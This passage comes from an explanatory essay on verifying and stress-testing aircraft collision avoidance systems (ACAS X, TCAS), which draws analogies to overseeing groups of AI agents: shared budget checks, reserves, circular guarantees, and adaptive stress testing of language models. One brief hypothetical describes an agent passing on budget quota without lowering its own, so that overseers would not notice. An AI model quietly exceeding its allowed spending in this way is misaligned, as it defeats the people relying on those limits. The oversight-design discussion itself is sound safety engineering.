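Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe when the ownship flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, which is faster than airliners cruise. At 964 feet per second, the exact system failed again, so a proof for a narrow range of conditions doesn't rule out a failure just outside that range. They also proved the rounded system safe, in about a minute, for a single pair of low speeds (200 feet per second for the ownship and 185 for the intruder).

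Other researchers got similar results with simpler networks modeled on ACAS X. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019), Julian and Kochenderfer proved that some of these networks were safe if the aircraft's movements stayed within certain bounds, and found potentially unsafe encounters when they loosened the bounds. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) applied Jeannin and colleagues' approach, which uses a proved safe region for vertical advice, to networks instead of a table. Its software confirmed safety for the "do not climb" and "do not descend" cases in about 20 minutes each. It also found an unsafe reversal, in which the network advised a climb of at least 1,500 feet per minute and then a descent at the same rate.

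### A network with a list of its mistakes

In the most recent work, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), Christensen, Stefani and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center accept that the network will make some errors. They run it on every point of the table it is meant to replace and list each point where it gives the wrong advisory. In flight, the system checks this list first and uses the network only if the situation is not there. In their best designs, the network was right for at least 97% of the points.

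They tried this on two simplified open-source systems, one for turns and one for climbs and descents. The combination was almost a thousand times smaller than the original table for turns and more than ten times smaller for climbs and descents. It gave the same advice as the table at every point. The full tables for the real systems are up to 10,000 times larger than these, so checking them exhaustively would take much more work. The guarantee also applies only at the grid points. An earlier version checked whole regions between them, but for a much smaller part of the table.

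Doing this for an AI agent would mean testing every situation it could meet, which is realistic only for a narrow task with a limited set of inputs. It also requires a correct answer for each situation. Christensen and colleagues treat the table's answers as correct, but a network that reproduced the run 13 table perfectly would also reproduce its 15 billion counterexamples.

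## Proving safety when every aircraft maneuvers

The proof for run 13 of ACAS X assumed that the intruder flies straight. If the intruder can maneuver too, engineers can repair the proof either by covering everything the intruder might do within some physical limit, or by assuming a particular response and proving that the intruder will respond that way. Covering every response requires no cooperation from the intruder, but the ownship may have to maneuver much harder.

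### An encounter as a game

In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer cover every response. They treat the encounter as a game in which the ownship tries to avoid a near mid-air collision and the intruder may do anything within its limits. They don't expect intruders to aim for a collision, but a confused pilot might get in the way. Each round goes like this:

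1. ACAS X gives an advisory. It can be any advisory whose safe region contains the current situation, and the proof has to cover all of them.
2. The ownship's pilot picks a vertical acceleration of at most A, up or down, knowing the advisory but not what the intruder is about to do.
3. The intruder picks a vertical acceleration smaller than c, up or down.
4. Both aircraft fly on. The intruder may change its acceleration as often as it likes before the ownship gets another turn.

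The intruder can act more often than the ownship because ACAS X tracks the intruder's position and speed but not its acceleration, so the ownship can't count on reacting to every change.

By the theorem, the ownship has a *winning strategy*, a rule for choosing its acceleration that prevents a near mid-air collision whatever the intruder does. This result covers more intruder behavior than the run 13 proof did, but its guarantee for the pilot is weaker, since it ensures only that at least one way of obeying the advisory works, not every way.

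For an upward advisory, the ownship's strategy is to accelerate upward at a + c, where a is the usual quarter of g, until it is climbing at the target speed relative to the intruder, and then to accelerate upward at c. While the ownship is getting up to speed, its acceleration relative to the intruder is at least (a + c) − c = a, as it was when the intruder flew straight. The safe-region formula uses only relative heights and speeds, so it still applies unchanged.

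The formula stays the same, but the required maneuver is more demanding. If c is an eighth of g, the pilot must initially accelerate at three-eighths of g instead of a quarter. If the intruder keeps accelerating upward at nearly an eighth of g, after 20 seconds it is climbing at about 4,800 feet per minute. To keep climbing 1,500 feet per minute faster, the ownship has to reach 6,300 feet per minute, more than twice the strongest climb that ACAS X can advise. The theorem allows this because the model limits acceleration but not vertical speed.

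A separate theorem covers an intruder that can turn or change its ground speed, but not its vertical speed. The horizontal distance r may shrink at any rate from zero up to a maximum U, so the intruder could come within 500 feet horizontally at any time after (r − 500)/U seconds. The ownship must be more than 100 feet clear vertically by then and stay clear. This shrinks the safe region. Suppose both aircraft are level at the same altitude, 3,000 feet apart and closing at 300 feet per second. If the closing speed is fixed, the ownship has 8.3 seconds, and an immediate climb needs only 5.6. If the intruder could raise the closing speed to 600 feet per second, the ownship can count on only 4.2 seconds, and the climb is no longer provably safe.

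The most general theorem lets the intruder maneuver vertically and lets a later advisory correct the first. The proof must then bound the ownship's position when the second advisory arrives, so it also needs an upper limit b on how hard the pilot accelerates. The ownship's acceleration must lie between a + c and b − c, which requires b > a + 2c. Cleaveland and colleagues give half of g as the usual value of b, so with a at a quarter of g, c must be less than an eighth of g. But a pilot obeying an advisory accelerates at a quarter of g, so with these figures the theorem doesn't cover an intruder following its own collision avoidance system.

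Letting the intruder maneuver vertically made a single advisory only slightly harder to prove safe, with the proof script growing from 163 steps to 196. Allowing for a second advisory was much harder, and the proof script for that case has 2,782 steps and takes about 23 minutes to check.

### What cooperation changes in the game

In the later models, the ownship plans around an estimate of how hard the intruder will accelerate. It can assume the worst case, or start with a lower estimate and raise it if the intruder accelerates harder. The two aircraft can also agree on an acceleration limit, or the ownship can announce one that the intruder must respect. A lower acceleration limit allows a gentler maneuver.

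Cleaveland and colleagues did not prove a separate theorem for cooperating intruders, and the strategy in their proof uses the worst case. Their model also makes a broken promise easier to handle than it would be in flight. If the intruder picks an acceleration above the estimate, neither aircraft moves until the intruder picks again or the ownship revises its plan, whereas a real ownship would notice only after the intruder's speed had begun to change.

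The worst-case strategy works only if the ownship is more maneuverable than the intruder, so two aircraft can't both rely on it. If A₁ and A₂ are their greatest accelerations, the first needs A₁ ≥ a + A₂ and the second needs A₂ ≥ a + A₁. Adding these gives 0 ≥ 2a, which is impossible because a is positive. Two equally capable agents therefore have to rule out some of each other's actions, as aircraft do with "do not climb" instructions.

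### Proofs that depend on each other

*Assume-guarantee reasoning* starts from such promises. Engineers first prove that each agent is safe if the others behave as assumed. They then prove that the others do behave that way, which is the step that is easy to get wrong.

Suppose aircraft 1 is 300 feet above aircraft 2 and their paths are about to cross. One team of engineers proves that aircraft 1 will never descend, provided aircraft 2 never climbs. Another team proves that aircraft 2 will never climb, provided aircraft 1 never descends. Combining the two proofs to show that the aircraft will stay apart would be circular, because each proof assumes the other's conclusion. If aircraft 1 descends while aircraft 2 climbs, both theorems are still true, because the condition in each has failed.

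Adding time can break the circle. Suppose the engineers prove that aircraft 1 won't descend in the next second if aircraft 2 hasn't yet climbed, and that aircraft 2 won't climb in the next second if aircraft 1 hasn't yet descended. If both start level, neither moves toward the other in the first second, so neither does in the next, and so on throughout the encounter. Each aircraft's behavior now depends only on what the other has already done. Another solution is to prove that aircraft 1 never descends, whatever aircraft 2 does. The proof for aircraft 2 can then safely assume this.

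The same check works for AI agents. For example, a coding agent might be guaranteed to submit only sound code if the reviewer is strict, while the reviewer is guaranteed to be strict if the code looks sound. Neither guarantee is reliable unless one of them holds without depending on the other.

### TCAS as a set of connected parts

*On the Formal Verification of the TCAS Conflict Resolution Algorithms* (Lygeros and Lynch, 1997) outlines a proof for two aircraft with TCAS. The model divides each aircraft into its airframe, sensors, threat detection, choice of advisory and pilot, with a radio channel in each direction between the two aircraft. Lygeros and Lynch assume that both pilots obey and that neither aircraft turns or changes its horizontal speed. They also assume that the two advisories eventually stop changing and have opposite senses, one upward and one downward.

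The proof follows a single number,

S = z + τV.

Here z is the height of the climbing aircraft above the descending one, and τ is the time left until they are closest horizontally. V is the smallest relative vertical speed that the two advisories allow, minus an allowance for measurement error. Once both pilots are complying, z rises by at least V each second while τV falls by V, so S never decreases. At the closest approach, τ is zero, so S equals the actual vertical distance.

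Suppose one airliner in the opening example climbs and the other descends. Both reach 1,500 feet per minute about 8.1 seconds after the warning, when they are 78 feet apart vertically. Ignoring measurement error, V is 50 feet per second and τ is 16.9 seconds, so S is about 920 feet, and the proof guarantees that they pass at least that far apart.

Lygeros and Lynch assumed that the two aircraft choose opposite senses, which the coordination protocol must ensure, but they left this to be proved. Cleaveland and colleagues later criticized them for the assumption. The protocol's rules suggest a way to prove it without circular reasoning. The aircraft with the lower address can reverse only once, so its choice is eventually final, and the other must then take the opposite sense. This argument still requires messages to arrive, and in the right order.

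Livadas, Lygeros and Lynch (2000), in *High-level modeling and analysis of the traffic alert and collision avoidance system*, developed the models further and outlined a method for finding conditions under which TCAS keeps enough vertical distance. Karlsson (2001), in *High-Level Modelling and Analysis of TCAS*, a set of seminar slides about their work, explains that they sorted encounters into four groups:

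- TCAS never issues an advisory.
- The advisories keep the higher aircraft above the lower one.
- The advisories make the aircraft cross altitudes.
- TCAS first advises a crossing and then reverses it.

Each group has its own safety condition, and an encounter that initially meets all of them is safe. Crossings are treated separately so that their stricter requirements don't weaken the result for encounters without a crossing, which are more common.

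The analysis assumed exact sensors, obedient pilots and aircraft that can change vertical speed instantly. Karlsson asks in the slides what such a heavily simplified safety analysis is worth. It can't show that TCAS is safe when a pilot disobeys, as happened over Überlingen. But each assumption is a requirement on some other part of the system, such as pilot training or the radio link, and someone can be made responsible for meeting it. Nobody on the sepsis teams was responsible for the whole program in this way.

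### Compatible maneuvers without negotiation

In 2005, Dowek, Muñoz and Carreño proposed a different way to show that the assumptions hold. Each aircraft calculates its own maneuver from both aircraft's positions and velocities. The aircraft exchange no proposals, and neither leads. The researchers proved that the two maneuvers are compatible and checked the geometry with the theorem prover PVS.

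A simplified rule shows how this is possible. Each aircraft subtracts the other's altitude from its own, then climbs if the result is positive and descends if it is negative. If one gets +40 feet, the other gets −40, so they choose opposite directions. If their altitudes are equal, they can compare how far north they are, and then how far east. Two aircraft in different places must differ in at least one of these three measures.

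When turning, the two aircraft need to make the same choice rather than opposite ones. Let (x, y) be the other aircraft's horizontal position relative to this one, and (u, w) its relative velocity. Seen from the other aircraft, all four numbers change sign, so xw − yu stays the same. Both aircraft can use the sign of xw − yu to decide whether to pass each other clockwise or counterclockwise.

With this method, the two aircraft need only the same rule for choosing directions, so products from different companies could work together. Neither needs to know the other's software, as it would with Asmar's method of predicting the other aircraft's decision. But they still need to agree on the measurements, or each may calculate that it is the higher one. Broadcasting positions helps if both aircraft calculate from the same broadcasts.

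The proof must show that each maneuver puts enough distance between the aircraft, as well as that their directions are compatible. In *Formal Verification of Distributed Aircraft Controllers*, Loos, Renshaw and Platzer object that Dowek and colleagues' maneuvers consist of straight lines joined at corners, which real aircraft can't fly.

### Roundabouts and reserved discs

In the roundabout maneuver that Platzer and Clarke verified in 2009, the aircraft agree on a circle, join it along curves and fly around it in the same direction at the same turning rate until they can leave. While they circle, the pattern they form rotates as a whole, so the distance between any two of them stays constant. Each aircraft has to follow the agreed circle and turning rate, and the group needs enough empty airspace to join and leave the circle.

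Another aircraft may arrive after the others have agreed on their circle. In *Quantified Differential Invariants* (2011), Platzer called proving safety in such cases "essentially unsolved" and presented a method for it. In 2013, Loos and colleagues used this line of work to prove two designs safe for any number of aircraft, including late arrivals.

In their Big Disc design, each aircraft carries an imaginary disc around with it. If ρ is the radius of the tightest circle the aircraft can fly, the disc has radius 2ρ. Each aircraft follows four rules:

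1. Fly freely while the edge of the disc is more than a distance p from the edge of every other disc.
2. When the gap to another disc shrinks to p, leave the disc where it is and start circling inside it. The other aircraft does the same.
3. While circling, keep turning in the same direction and never leave the disc.
4. Resume free flight only from the center of the disc.

The theorem is that if the discs start far enough apart, no two aircraft ever come within p of each other. Each aircraft can be checked individually for staying inside its disc, and every combination of positions inside separate discs is safe. The discs therefore turn a joint property into one that passes the product test. They also prevent knock-on effects, because a circling aircraft never needs space outside its disc and so never forces a third aircraft to move out of the way.

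This takes a lot of airspace. An airliner flying at 800 feet per second and banking at 25 degrees turns in a circle with a radius of about 7 nautical miles. Two such aircraft would have to start circling when they were still 28 nautical miles plus p apart. Controllers normally allow cruising airliners at the same altitude to come within 5 nautical miles of each other. The design suits small drones better, because the turning radius grows with the square of the speed. At 50 feet per second and a 30-degree bank, the distance would be about 540 feet plus p.

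The Small Discs design halves the radius by placing the disc to one side, so that the aircraft is always on its edge. Aircraft with their discs on the outer sides can pass with only p between them. An aircraft may also flip its disc to the other side if there is room, which can avoid an unnecessary maneuver. But if two aircraft flip their discs into the same empty space at the same moment, the discs could overlap, even though each flip would be safe alone. The model prevents this by letting only one aircraft flip at a time, so a real version would need a protocol to coordinate flips.

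An operator could reserve resources for AI agents in the same way. Four agents that share a budget could each get a quarter of it, and their combined spending would never exceed the total. As with the discs, the reserve has to be large enough for an agent to stop safely. An agent moving a database, for example, needs enough storage to undo a half-finished move. Much of the reserve would sit idle, but no one would have to coordinate every action.

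Loos and colleagues designed these controllers, which are not in service, so that their safety could be proved. The model is two-dimensional, and it assumes that each aircraft keeps a constant speed, detects the others' discs in time and obeys the rules. The theorem rules out collisions but doesn't guarantee that any aircraft makes progress, so aircraft could circle until they ran out of fuel without contradicting it. In *Decentralized cooperative policy for conflict resolution in multi-vehicle systems*, Pallottino, Scordio and colleagues had earlier proposed a similar policy for vehicles that all follow the same traffic rules. They had evidence from random simulations, but no proof, that the vehicles would keep making progress.

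## Searching by simulation with two and three aircraft

The proofs for ACAS X left out important parts of the real system, such as the coordination messages. A simulator can include them because it runs the actual software, without anyone having to describe it mathematically first. But it tests only one encounter at a time, so even a million safe encounters can't prove that the untested ones are safe.

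In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) describe a way to search for failures. They belonged to the team that validated ACAS X, and the FAA gave them prototypes as compiled programs whose internal state they couldn't see. In their simulator, every aircraft carries the software and exchanges coordination messages. The pilots obey every advisory, after a delay of five seconds for the first and three seconds for each later one. During the first delay they keep flying as intended, and during later delays they keep following the previous advisory. The sensors add no random errors.

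### Encounter models

Failures are useful to engineers only if the simulated traffic resembles real traffic. An *encounter model* is a statistical model of how aircraft behave near one another, from which engineers can generate as many encounters as they need. For encounters between two aircraft, Lee and colleagues used the model that Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2008) describe in *Correlated Encounter Model for Cooperative Aircraft in the National Airspace System*.

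Katz and colleagues explain how engineers build such a model from radar data:

1. Search the recorded tracks for aircraft that came close to each other, and extract quantities such as altitude and speed.
2. Fit a probability distribution to the way these encounters begin.
3. Fit a second distribution to the way each quantity changes from one moment to the next.

The model has to capture how the quantities depend on each other. Aircraft at high altitudes tend to fly faster, for example, so drawing altitude and speed separately would produce unrealistic traffic. If a controller has already told one of the two aircraft to turn, their paths are also related, and a *correlated* model generates both together. For aircraft that fly by sight without a controller, engineers can generate each path separately and then combine them.

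The simplest way to use an encounter model is to draw encounters at random and count the failures. This is slow when failures are rare. If one encounter in a billion ends in a near mid-air collision, engineers have to simulate billions to get a reliable estimate. They can save time by drawing dangerous encounters more often and giving each one less weight. If they draw one type 100 times as often as it occurs, each failure of that type counts as one hundredth of a failure.

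Engineers can also design difficult encounters by hand. Drumm (1996) tested TCAS with accelerations slightly above typical values and maneuvers timed to create the worst situation for the system. Hand-designed tests cover only the difficulties that somebody has thought of.

### How adaptive stress testing works

In adaptive stress testing, a program searches for the difficult encounters. It needs very little access to the simulator. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) lists three functions: one resets the simulation, one advances it by a step, and one reports whether it has ended.

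The search program controls the simulation through its random numbers. A computer generates these from a starting number called a *seed*, and the same seed always produces the same numbers. The search program supplies a seed for each simulated second. The seed determines the pilots' turns and changes of airspeed, and also their vertical movement when they aren't following an advisory. The simulator then returns the probability of what the pilots did, whether a near mid-air collision occurred, and how close the aircraft came. The search program doesn't receive the aircraft's positions. To return to an earlier moment, it resets the simulation and supplies the same seeds up to that point.

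The method for choosing seeds is *Monte Carlo tree search*, which programmers also use for board games. The tree records the sequences of seeds tried so far. For each starting situation, the search goes like this:

1. Begin at the first second. At each second, either add a new seed or pick one from the tree.
2. On reaching a point that is not yet in the tree, add it and finish the encounter with random seeds.
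3. Score the encounter, and use the score to update the average for each choice that led to it.
4. Repeat, 2,000 times in the two-aircraft tests, and keep the encounter with the best score.

When the program picks an existing seed, it takes the one with the highest value of

Q + c√(ln N / n).

Here Q is the average score after choosing that seed, n is the number of times the program has chosen it, and N is the number of times it has reached this point in the encounter. The constant c was 100. The second term is large for seeds that the program has rarely tried, which stops it from settling too early on the first promising one. Another rule limits the number of seeds at each point to about 0.5 × N^0.85. After 100 visits this allows about 25 seeds, so the program has to try some of them repeatedly.

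The score determines what kind of failure the search finds. Almost any two aircraft can collide if one pilot swerves at the last moment, and engineers learn little from that. If pₜ is the probability of the pilots' behavior in second t, an encounter gets

Σ ln pₜ + R if it ends in a near mid-air collision,

Σ ln pₜ − d if it doesn't,

where R is a fixed reward and d is the closest distance between the aircraft. The penalty d guides the search before it has found any failure, because missing by 600 feet scores better than missing by 3,000. Once the search has found a failure, it can improve the score only by finding a more likely one. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. Suppose one failure requires three turns that each have a probability of 1 in 10, and another requires a single swerve with a probability of one in a million. If the rest of the flying is equally likely,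 the turns contribute −6.9 and the swerve −13.8, so the search keeps the failure with the turns.

Lee and colleagues compared the tree search with random sampling, giving both the same time on a laptop. The tree search found more failures the longer it ran, while random sampling found none. But when the tree search finds nothing, nobody knows whether the encounter is safe or the search missed a failure. Koren and colleagues add that the search needs accurate models of everyone involved and can get stuck on a failure that is not the most likely one.

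According to Katz and colleagues, researchers have since extended the method to self-driving cars and large language models. An overseer could test a group of AI agents this way by using the seeds that control the models' random choices, and the models would supply the probabilities. The overseer would still have to define a distance from failure, such as the money left in a shared budget. The amount of computation is a bigger obstacle. Two thousand runs of up to 50 steps each would take up to 100,000 steps for each starting situation, and each step might require a call to a large model for every agent.

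### The failures with two aircraft

Lee and colleagues tested run 13 of ACAS X, the version that Jeannin and colleagues had checked. They searched 100 encounters and found a near mid-air collision in 18. They sorted these by hand into several types:

- *Crossing during the pilot's delay.* In one encounter, the system told the pilot of the first aircraft to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude before the pilot reacted. The climb therefore began from below the other aircraft. The system later reversed its advice, but too late.
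- *Fast turns and descents.* One aircraft turned at about one and a half times the standard rate while the other descended quickly. The turn shortened the time left before they met, and ACAS X has to estimate that time from distance, direction and altitude.
- *Flying the wrong way at first.* Some pilots moved against the advisory during the delay and then complied. ACAS X resolved most encounters of this kind, and the others usually involved very aggressive flying.
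- *Sudden maneuvers.* Two aircraft were about to pass safely at different altitudes when one accelerated toward the other. Too little time remained for any advice to work.

Most of the failures had more than one cause. In the first example, the aircraft were also turning toward each other, and the first aircraft had made two vertical maneuvers before it received any advice.

Sudden maneuvers are probably even rarer in flight than in the simulator, because real pilots get a traffic advisory first and the simulated ones didn't. The designers could make ACAS X intervene earlier in case a pilot does something reckless, but it would then interrupt many pilots who are flying safely. Because the search favors likely failures, the designers can judge more easily whether preventing a failure justifies those interruptions.

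### Find rates and risks

The 18% is the rate at which the search found failures, and it is almost no evidence about the risk of flying. The researchers started with encounters that were already likely to become dangerous, then searched for the sequence of pilot behavior that would make each one fail.

Random simulations give a better idea of the risk. Lee and colleagues report results from MIT Lincoln Laboratory for a later version of ACAS Xa. In 6 million simulated encounters from the American model, the probability of a near mid-air collision was 174 in a million per encounter, about a thousand times lower than the search's find rate. The risk per flight is lower still, because most flights never have such an encounter.

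TCAS version 7.1 had 218 near mid-air collisions per million on the same encounters, so ACAS Xa reduced the risk by 20%. On another set of 75 million encounters, the rate fell 17%, from 436 per million to 363. It fell 54% on a much smaller set that tests reversals. ACAS Xa also interrupted pilots less, with 52% fewer alerts and 46% fewer reversals in a set of about 293,000 encounters.

### Testing a new version against the old one

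A new system that is safer on average can still fail where the old one succeeded. Chludzinski (1999), who evaluated version 7 of TCAS, warns that a fix for one type of encounter often makes others worse. Engineers therefore want to find the encounters in which only the new system fails.

To find encounters where ACAS X did worse than TCAS, Lee and colleagues ran paired simulations, one with each system, using the same random seeds. The search scored an encounter higher when the aircraft with ACAS X came closer together and those with TCAS stayed farther apart. The simulated pilots flew identically until the two systems gave different advice. After that, the same seed could produce different flying, so the comparison was not perfectly controlled.

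They searched 2,700 starting situations, kept the ten best-scoring encounters from each, and then repeated the search with the two systems exchanged:

| | Near mid-air collisions found | Starting situations they came from |
|---|---|---|
| Only ACAS X fails | 28 | 10 |
| Only TCAS fails | 39 | 22 |

The second column is probably the fairer comparison, because several failures from one starting situation may be variations on the same problem. By that count, the search found TCAS failing alone more than twice as often.

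The individual encounters are more useful to designers than the totals. In one encounter where only ACAS X failed, an aircraft was turning and climbing at more than 4,800 feet per minute. TCAS warned both pilots early enough, but ACAS X waited to alert them, and the climbing aircraft couldn't level off in time. Waiting also helps ACAS X avoid unnecessary alerts, so the designers can't simply remove the delay.

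Two aircraft approached almost head-on at nearly the same altitude. TCAS issued its first advisories just as the aircraft crossed in altitude, so obeying them brought the aircraft back together. TCAS reversed the advice, but the aircraft crossed again before the pilots responded. When the pilots followed the reversed advice, the aircraft crossed a third time, resulting in a near mid-air collision. ACAS X gave its advice slightly earlier and did not reverse it.

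An operator replacing one AI model with another could run the same kind of search. The new model may do better on average but be unsafe on some tasks that were safe with the old one, and people who relied on the old model won't expect the change.

### Combining advice about several aircraft

With three aircraft, avoiding one can mean flying toward another. In a pilot's account on Boldmethod, a flying website, an aircraft at 35,000 feet triggered a climb advisory for one at 36,000. That climb then triggered a climb advisory for the pilot's own aircraft at 37,000. Such encounters are rare. Asmar cites 3,803 encounters with more than one threat in nine months, 95% of them among three aircraft. Most began with two aircraft, and another joined later.

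TCAS first works out an advisory for each intruder as if no other were present. If all the advisories have the same sense, it issues the strongest. If their senses differ, it uses written rules either to choose one sense for all the intruders or to limit how fast the aircraft may climb and descend.

ACAS X combines the scores instead of the finished advisories. For each possible advisory, it takes the highest cost against any intruder and then issues the advisory for which this worst cost is lowest. Asmar gives an invented example:

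| | No advisory | Climb | Descend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost against intruder 1 | 13 | 11 | 7 |
| Cost against intruder 2 | 15 | 0 | 8 |
| Worst cost | 15 | 11 | 8 |
| Sum of costs | 28 | 11 | 15 |

Adding the costs would favor climbing, which works perfectly against the second intruder but badly against the first. Using the worst cost favors descending, which is reasonably good against both. Adding also counts the cost of disturbing the pilot once per intruder, although the pilot hears only one advisory, and this can delay a necessary warning. To keep distant aircraft from influencing the choice, ACAS X includes only intruders that would cause an advisory on their own.

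Asmar proved that with this method, ACAS X never warns the pilot earlier about several intruders than it would if it met each one separately. If "no advisory" has the lowest cost against each intruder separately, its worst cost across all of them is also the lowest. This is a weakness because it takes longer to get above or below two aircraft than one, so an earlier warning would sometimes help.

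When the advisories conflict, ACAS X can also issue a *multithreat level-off*, which tells the pilot to keep vertical speed within 250 feet per minute in either direction. This makes sense for an aircraft caught between two others, as long as they move away. Asmar simulated encounters among three aircraft and measured how many near mid-air collisions remained, compared with having no collision avoidance system:

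| Aircraft with a system | ACAS X | TCAS |
|---|---|---|
| One (counting only its own near mid-air collisions) | 9.3% | 12.0% |
| Two | 10.1% | 11.3% |
| All three | 8.2% | 8.9% |

In his simulations of two aircraft with ACAS X, the coordination scheme he recommended left only 0.19%. A third aircraft therefore seems to make the problem much harder, although the encounters were not the same. When all three aircraft had ACAS X, the near mid-air collisions caused by the system itself were only 0.17% of the original number. When one aircraft had no system, this rose to 1.5%. In many of these cases, the other equipped aircraft triggered an advisory that sent the pilot toward the unequipped one. Often the advisory was a level-off, and the unequipped aircraft had no system directing it to move away. ACAS X therefore blocks a level-off when an unequipped aircraft is too close vertically and not moving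 away fast enough.

An AI agent that stops and waits for other agents to work around it relies on them in the same way. Waiting is safe only if the other agents know they are supposed to move.

### Three aircraft that all level off

Lee and colleagues also searched 100 encounters among three aircraft, all using run 13 of ACAS X. They placed the aircraft at equal angles around a circle and pointed them at its center, which they would reach in about 40 seconds. The search found near mid-air collisions in 25 of the 100 encounters. This result doesn't establish how much more dangerous three aircraft are than two, because the starting situations were artificial and the search ran half as many simulations per encounter as it did for two aircraft.

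Some of the failures were like those with two aircraft. In another, the middle aircraft had one below it and another descending from above, and the researchers weren't sure that any advice would have worked. The most important failures involved the coordination protocol. In these, all three aircraft received a multithreat advisory telling them to fly at the same vertical rate. The pilots obeyed, the aircraft came together without gaining vertical separation, and one such encounter ended in a near mid-air collision after 38 seconds.

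The two-aircraft protocol depends on opposite senses, and three aircraft can't all have opposite senses. If A goes up, B has to go down, and then C matches one of them whichever way it goes. Mathematicians know this as the problem of coloring the corners of a triangle with two colors so that no two corners match. To prove that it is impossible, write +1 for up and −1 for down. Each pair has to satisfy

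s_A s_B = −1, s_B s_C = −1, s_A s_C = −1.

Multiplying the left sides together gives (s_A s_B s_C)², which is 1. Multiplying the right sides gives −1, so no choice of senses satisfies all three conditions.

Adding level flight as a third option removes this obstacle. Suppose the three aircraft start at the same altitude with the 25 seconds of warning from the opening example. If A climbs, B stays level and C descends, A ends up about 460 feet above B, and C about 460 feet below it.

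The aircraft can reach this arrangement with pairwise messages. A decides to pass above B and C, and B decides to pass above C. B then receives "do not climb" from A and "do not descend" from C, so it levels off. A and C each receive two messages that agree.

But separate pairs can also choose incompatible directions. Suppose A is to pass above B, B above C, and C above A. Each pair has chosen opposite directions, as the protocol requires, but the three choices can't all be carried out. Each aircraft receives one "do not climb" and one "do not descend", and under the rules that Asmar describes, all three level off. Three pairs can choose their directions in eight ways. Six of these put the aircraft in a definite order from top to bottom, and the other two form a loop.

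A simplified rule shows how a loop can arise. In each pair, the aircraft that would be higher when the two meet passes above the other. A is level at 10,000 feet and C is level at 10,050. B is at 10,600 feet and descending at 25 feet per second. B meets C after 20 seconds, when B is at 10,100 feet, so B should pass above C. B meets A six seconds later at 9,950 feet, so A should pass above B. C is always higher than A, so C should pass above A. Each choice is sensible for its own pair, but together they form a loop, with A above B, B above C, and C above A.

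When Lee and colleagues reported the failure, the ACAS X developers said it was a known consequence of coordinating several aircraft in pairs. Normally only one aircraft receives conflicting messages, and it stays level while the others climb or descend around it. It is very rare for all three to receive them, but the TCAS and ACAS X teams both considered the problem important enough to work on. Lee and colleagues don't report what solution the teams chose.

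Loops can't form if every pair follows the same overall order. TCAS addresses don't impose one, because they determine only which aircraft leads in each pair, and the leader can still choose either direction. AI agents can often follow such an order. Suppose three coding agents have conflicting changes and each pair decides separately whose change goes first. Agent 1 could wait for agent 2, agent 2 for agent 3, and agent 3 for agent 1, so none would ever proceed. This can't happen if the agent with the lower number always goes first. An overseer who tested the agents only in pairs would never see the problem, because a loop of this kind needs at least three agents.

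## Central and distributed checking compared

The three aircraft that all leveled off got into trouble because each pair settled its own conflict and nobody looked at all three. A controller watching them on radar could have noticed the loop. For some groups of agents, the best arrangement is to have one overseer rule on every combination of actions. But that overseer has to receive every request, answer in time and keep working, and the agents can't act while they wait. A shared budget illustrates the drawbacks of both central and distributed checking.

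### Ten agents and one budget

Suppose a company has ten purchasing agents. Each may spend up to $10,000 a day, and together they may spend up to $60,000. A check that enforces only the individual limit would let them spend $100,000 a day.

On one day, four agents need $10,000 each and the other six need $2,000 each, all in purchases of $500. The total is $52,000, so an ideal check would allow every purchase.

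With *fixed quotas*, each agent may spend $6,000. The agents don't need to exchange messages, and the total can't exceed $60,000. But the four busy agents must stop at $6,000, so the company spends only $36,000 and blocks $16,000 of purchases that it could afford. Uneven quotas would help only if the company knew in advance which agents would be busy. Quotas that added up to more than $60,000 would be unsafe, because all ten agents might use theirs in full.

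Quotas often block spending that the overall limit would allow. If each agent's daily need is equally likely to be any amount from zero to $10,000, independently of the others, the total is within the limit on 86% of days, but all ten needs fit within the quotas on only 0.6% of days (0.6¹⁰). On average, the agents need $50,000 a day, of which the quotas allow $42,000.

With a *central counter*, an agent sends a request before each purchase. The counter approves it if the new total would be at most $60,000, records the amount and replies. On the example day, it approves all 104 purchases, which takes 208 messages. On the random days, it approves about $49,400 on average if it can approve part of a purchase.

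The counter has to check the total and record the purchase in one step. Otherwise, two agents could each look up the total, see that $5,000 was left, and both spend it. The counter also has to recognize repeated requests. If an approval gets lost on its way back, the agent will ask again, and the counter could charge the budget twice.

A central counter that checks every purchase can handle ten agents, but a thousand might overload it. If it needs 10 milliseconds per request, it can handle 100 requests a second, but a thousand agents that each buy something every five seconds would send 200. When the counter fails, the company has to either stop all purchases or let the agents buy unchecked.

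With *transferable quotas*, each agent starts with $6,000 and spends it without asking anyone. An agent that runs out asks another agent to transfer some of its quota. The giver lowers its own quota before it sends the transfer, so the quotas never add up to more than $60,000, even counting transfers in transit. If a transfer gets lost, the money becomes unusable but can't be spent twice. On the example day, each busy agent gets $4,000 from one of the quieter ones, which takes eight messages instead of 208.

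This works less well when agents go offline with money left in their quotas. If three of the six quieter agents disconnect after making their own purchases, the other agents can't use the $12,000 they have left. The remaining three can spare only $12,000 of the $16,000 that the busy agents need, so the company blocks $4,000 of purchases even though it is well below its limit. An agent may also have to ask several others before it finds one with money to spare, and when spending is close to the limit, this could take more messages than a counter would.

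| | Fixed quotas | Central counter | Transferable quotas |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Spending on the example day** | $36,000 | $52,000 | $52,000 |
| **Messages** | 0 | 208 | 8 |
| **Three quieter agents go offline** | No effect on the others | No effect on the others | $4,000 of permitted purchases blocked |
| **Counter goes offline** | No counter to fail | All purchases stop | No counter to fail |
| **What has to work correctly** | Each agent's limit | The counter | Each agent's limit and every transfer |

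The company also has to trust different things under each design. With a counter, it has to inspect only one program, as long as no payment can go through without the counter's approval. A bank can enforce fixed quotas as card limits, so an agent can't overspend even if it tries to. Transferable quotas are easier to abuse. If an agent passes on $4,000 of its quota without lowering its own, the total that the agents can spend rises by $4,000, and nobody will notice until someone adds up the accounts.

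A mixture of central and distributed checking may work best. The counter could hand out money in blocks of $2,000, which an agent then spends without asking again. On the example day, this takes 26 requests and 52 messages, and no purchase is blocked. If the counter fails, the agents can keep buying until they use up their current blocks.

### Why collision avoidance moved into the cockpit

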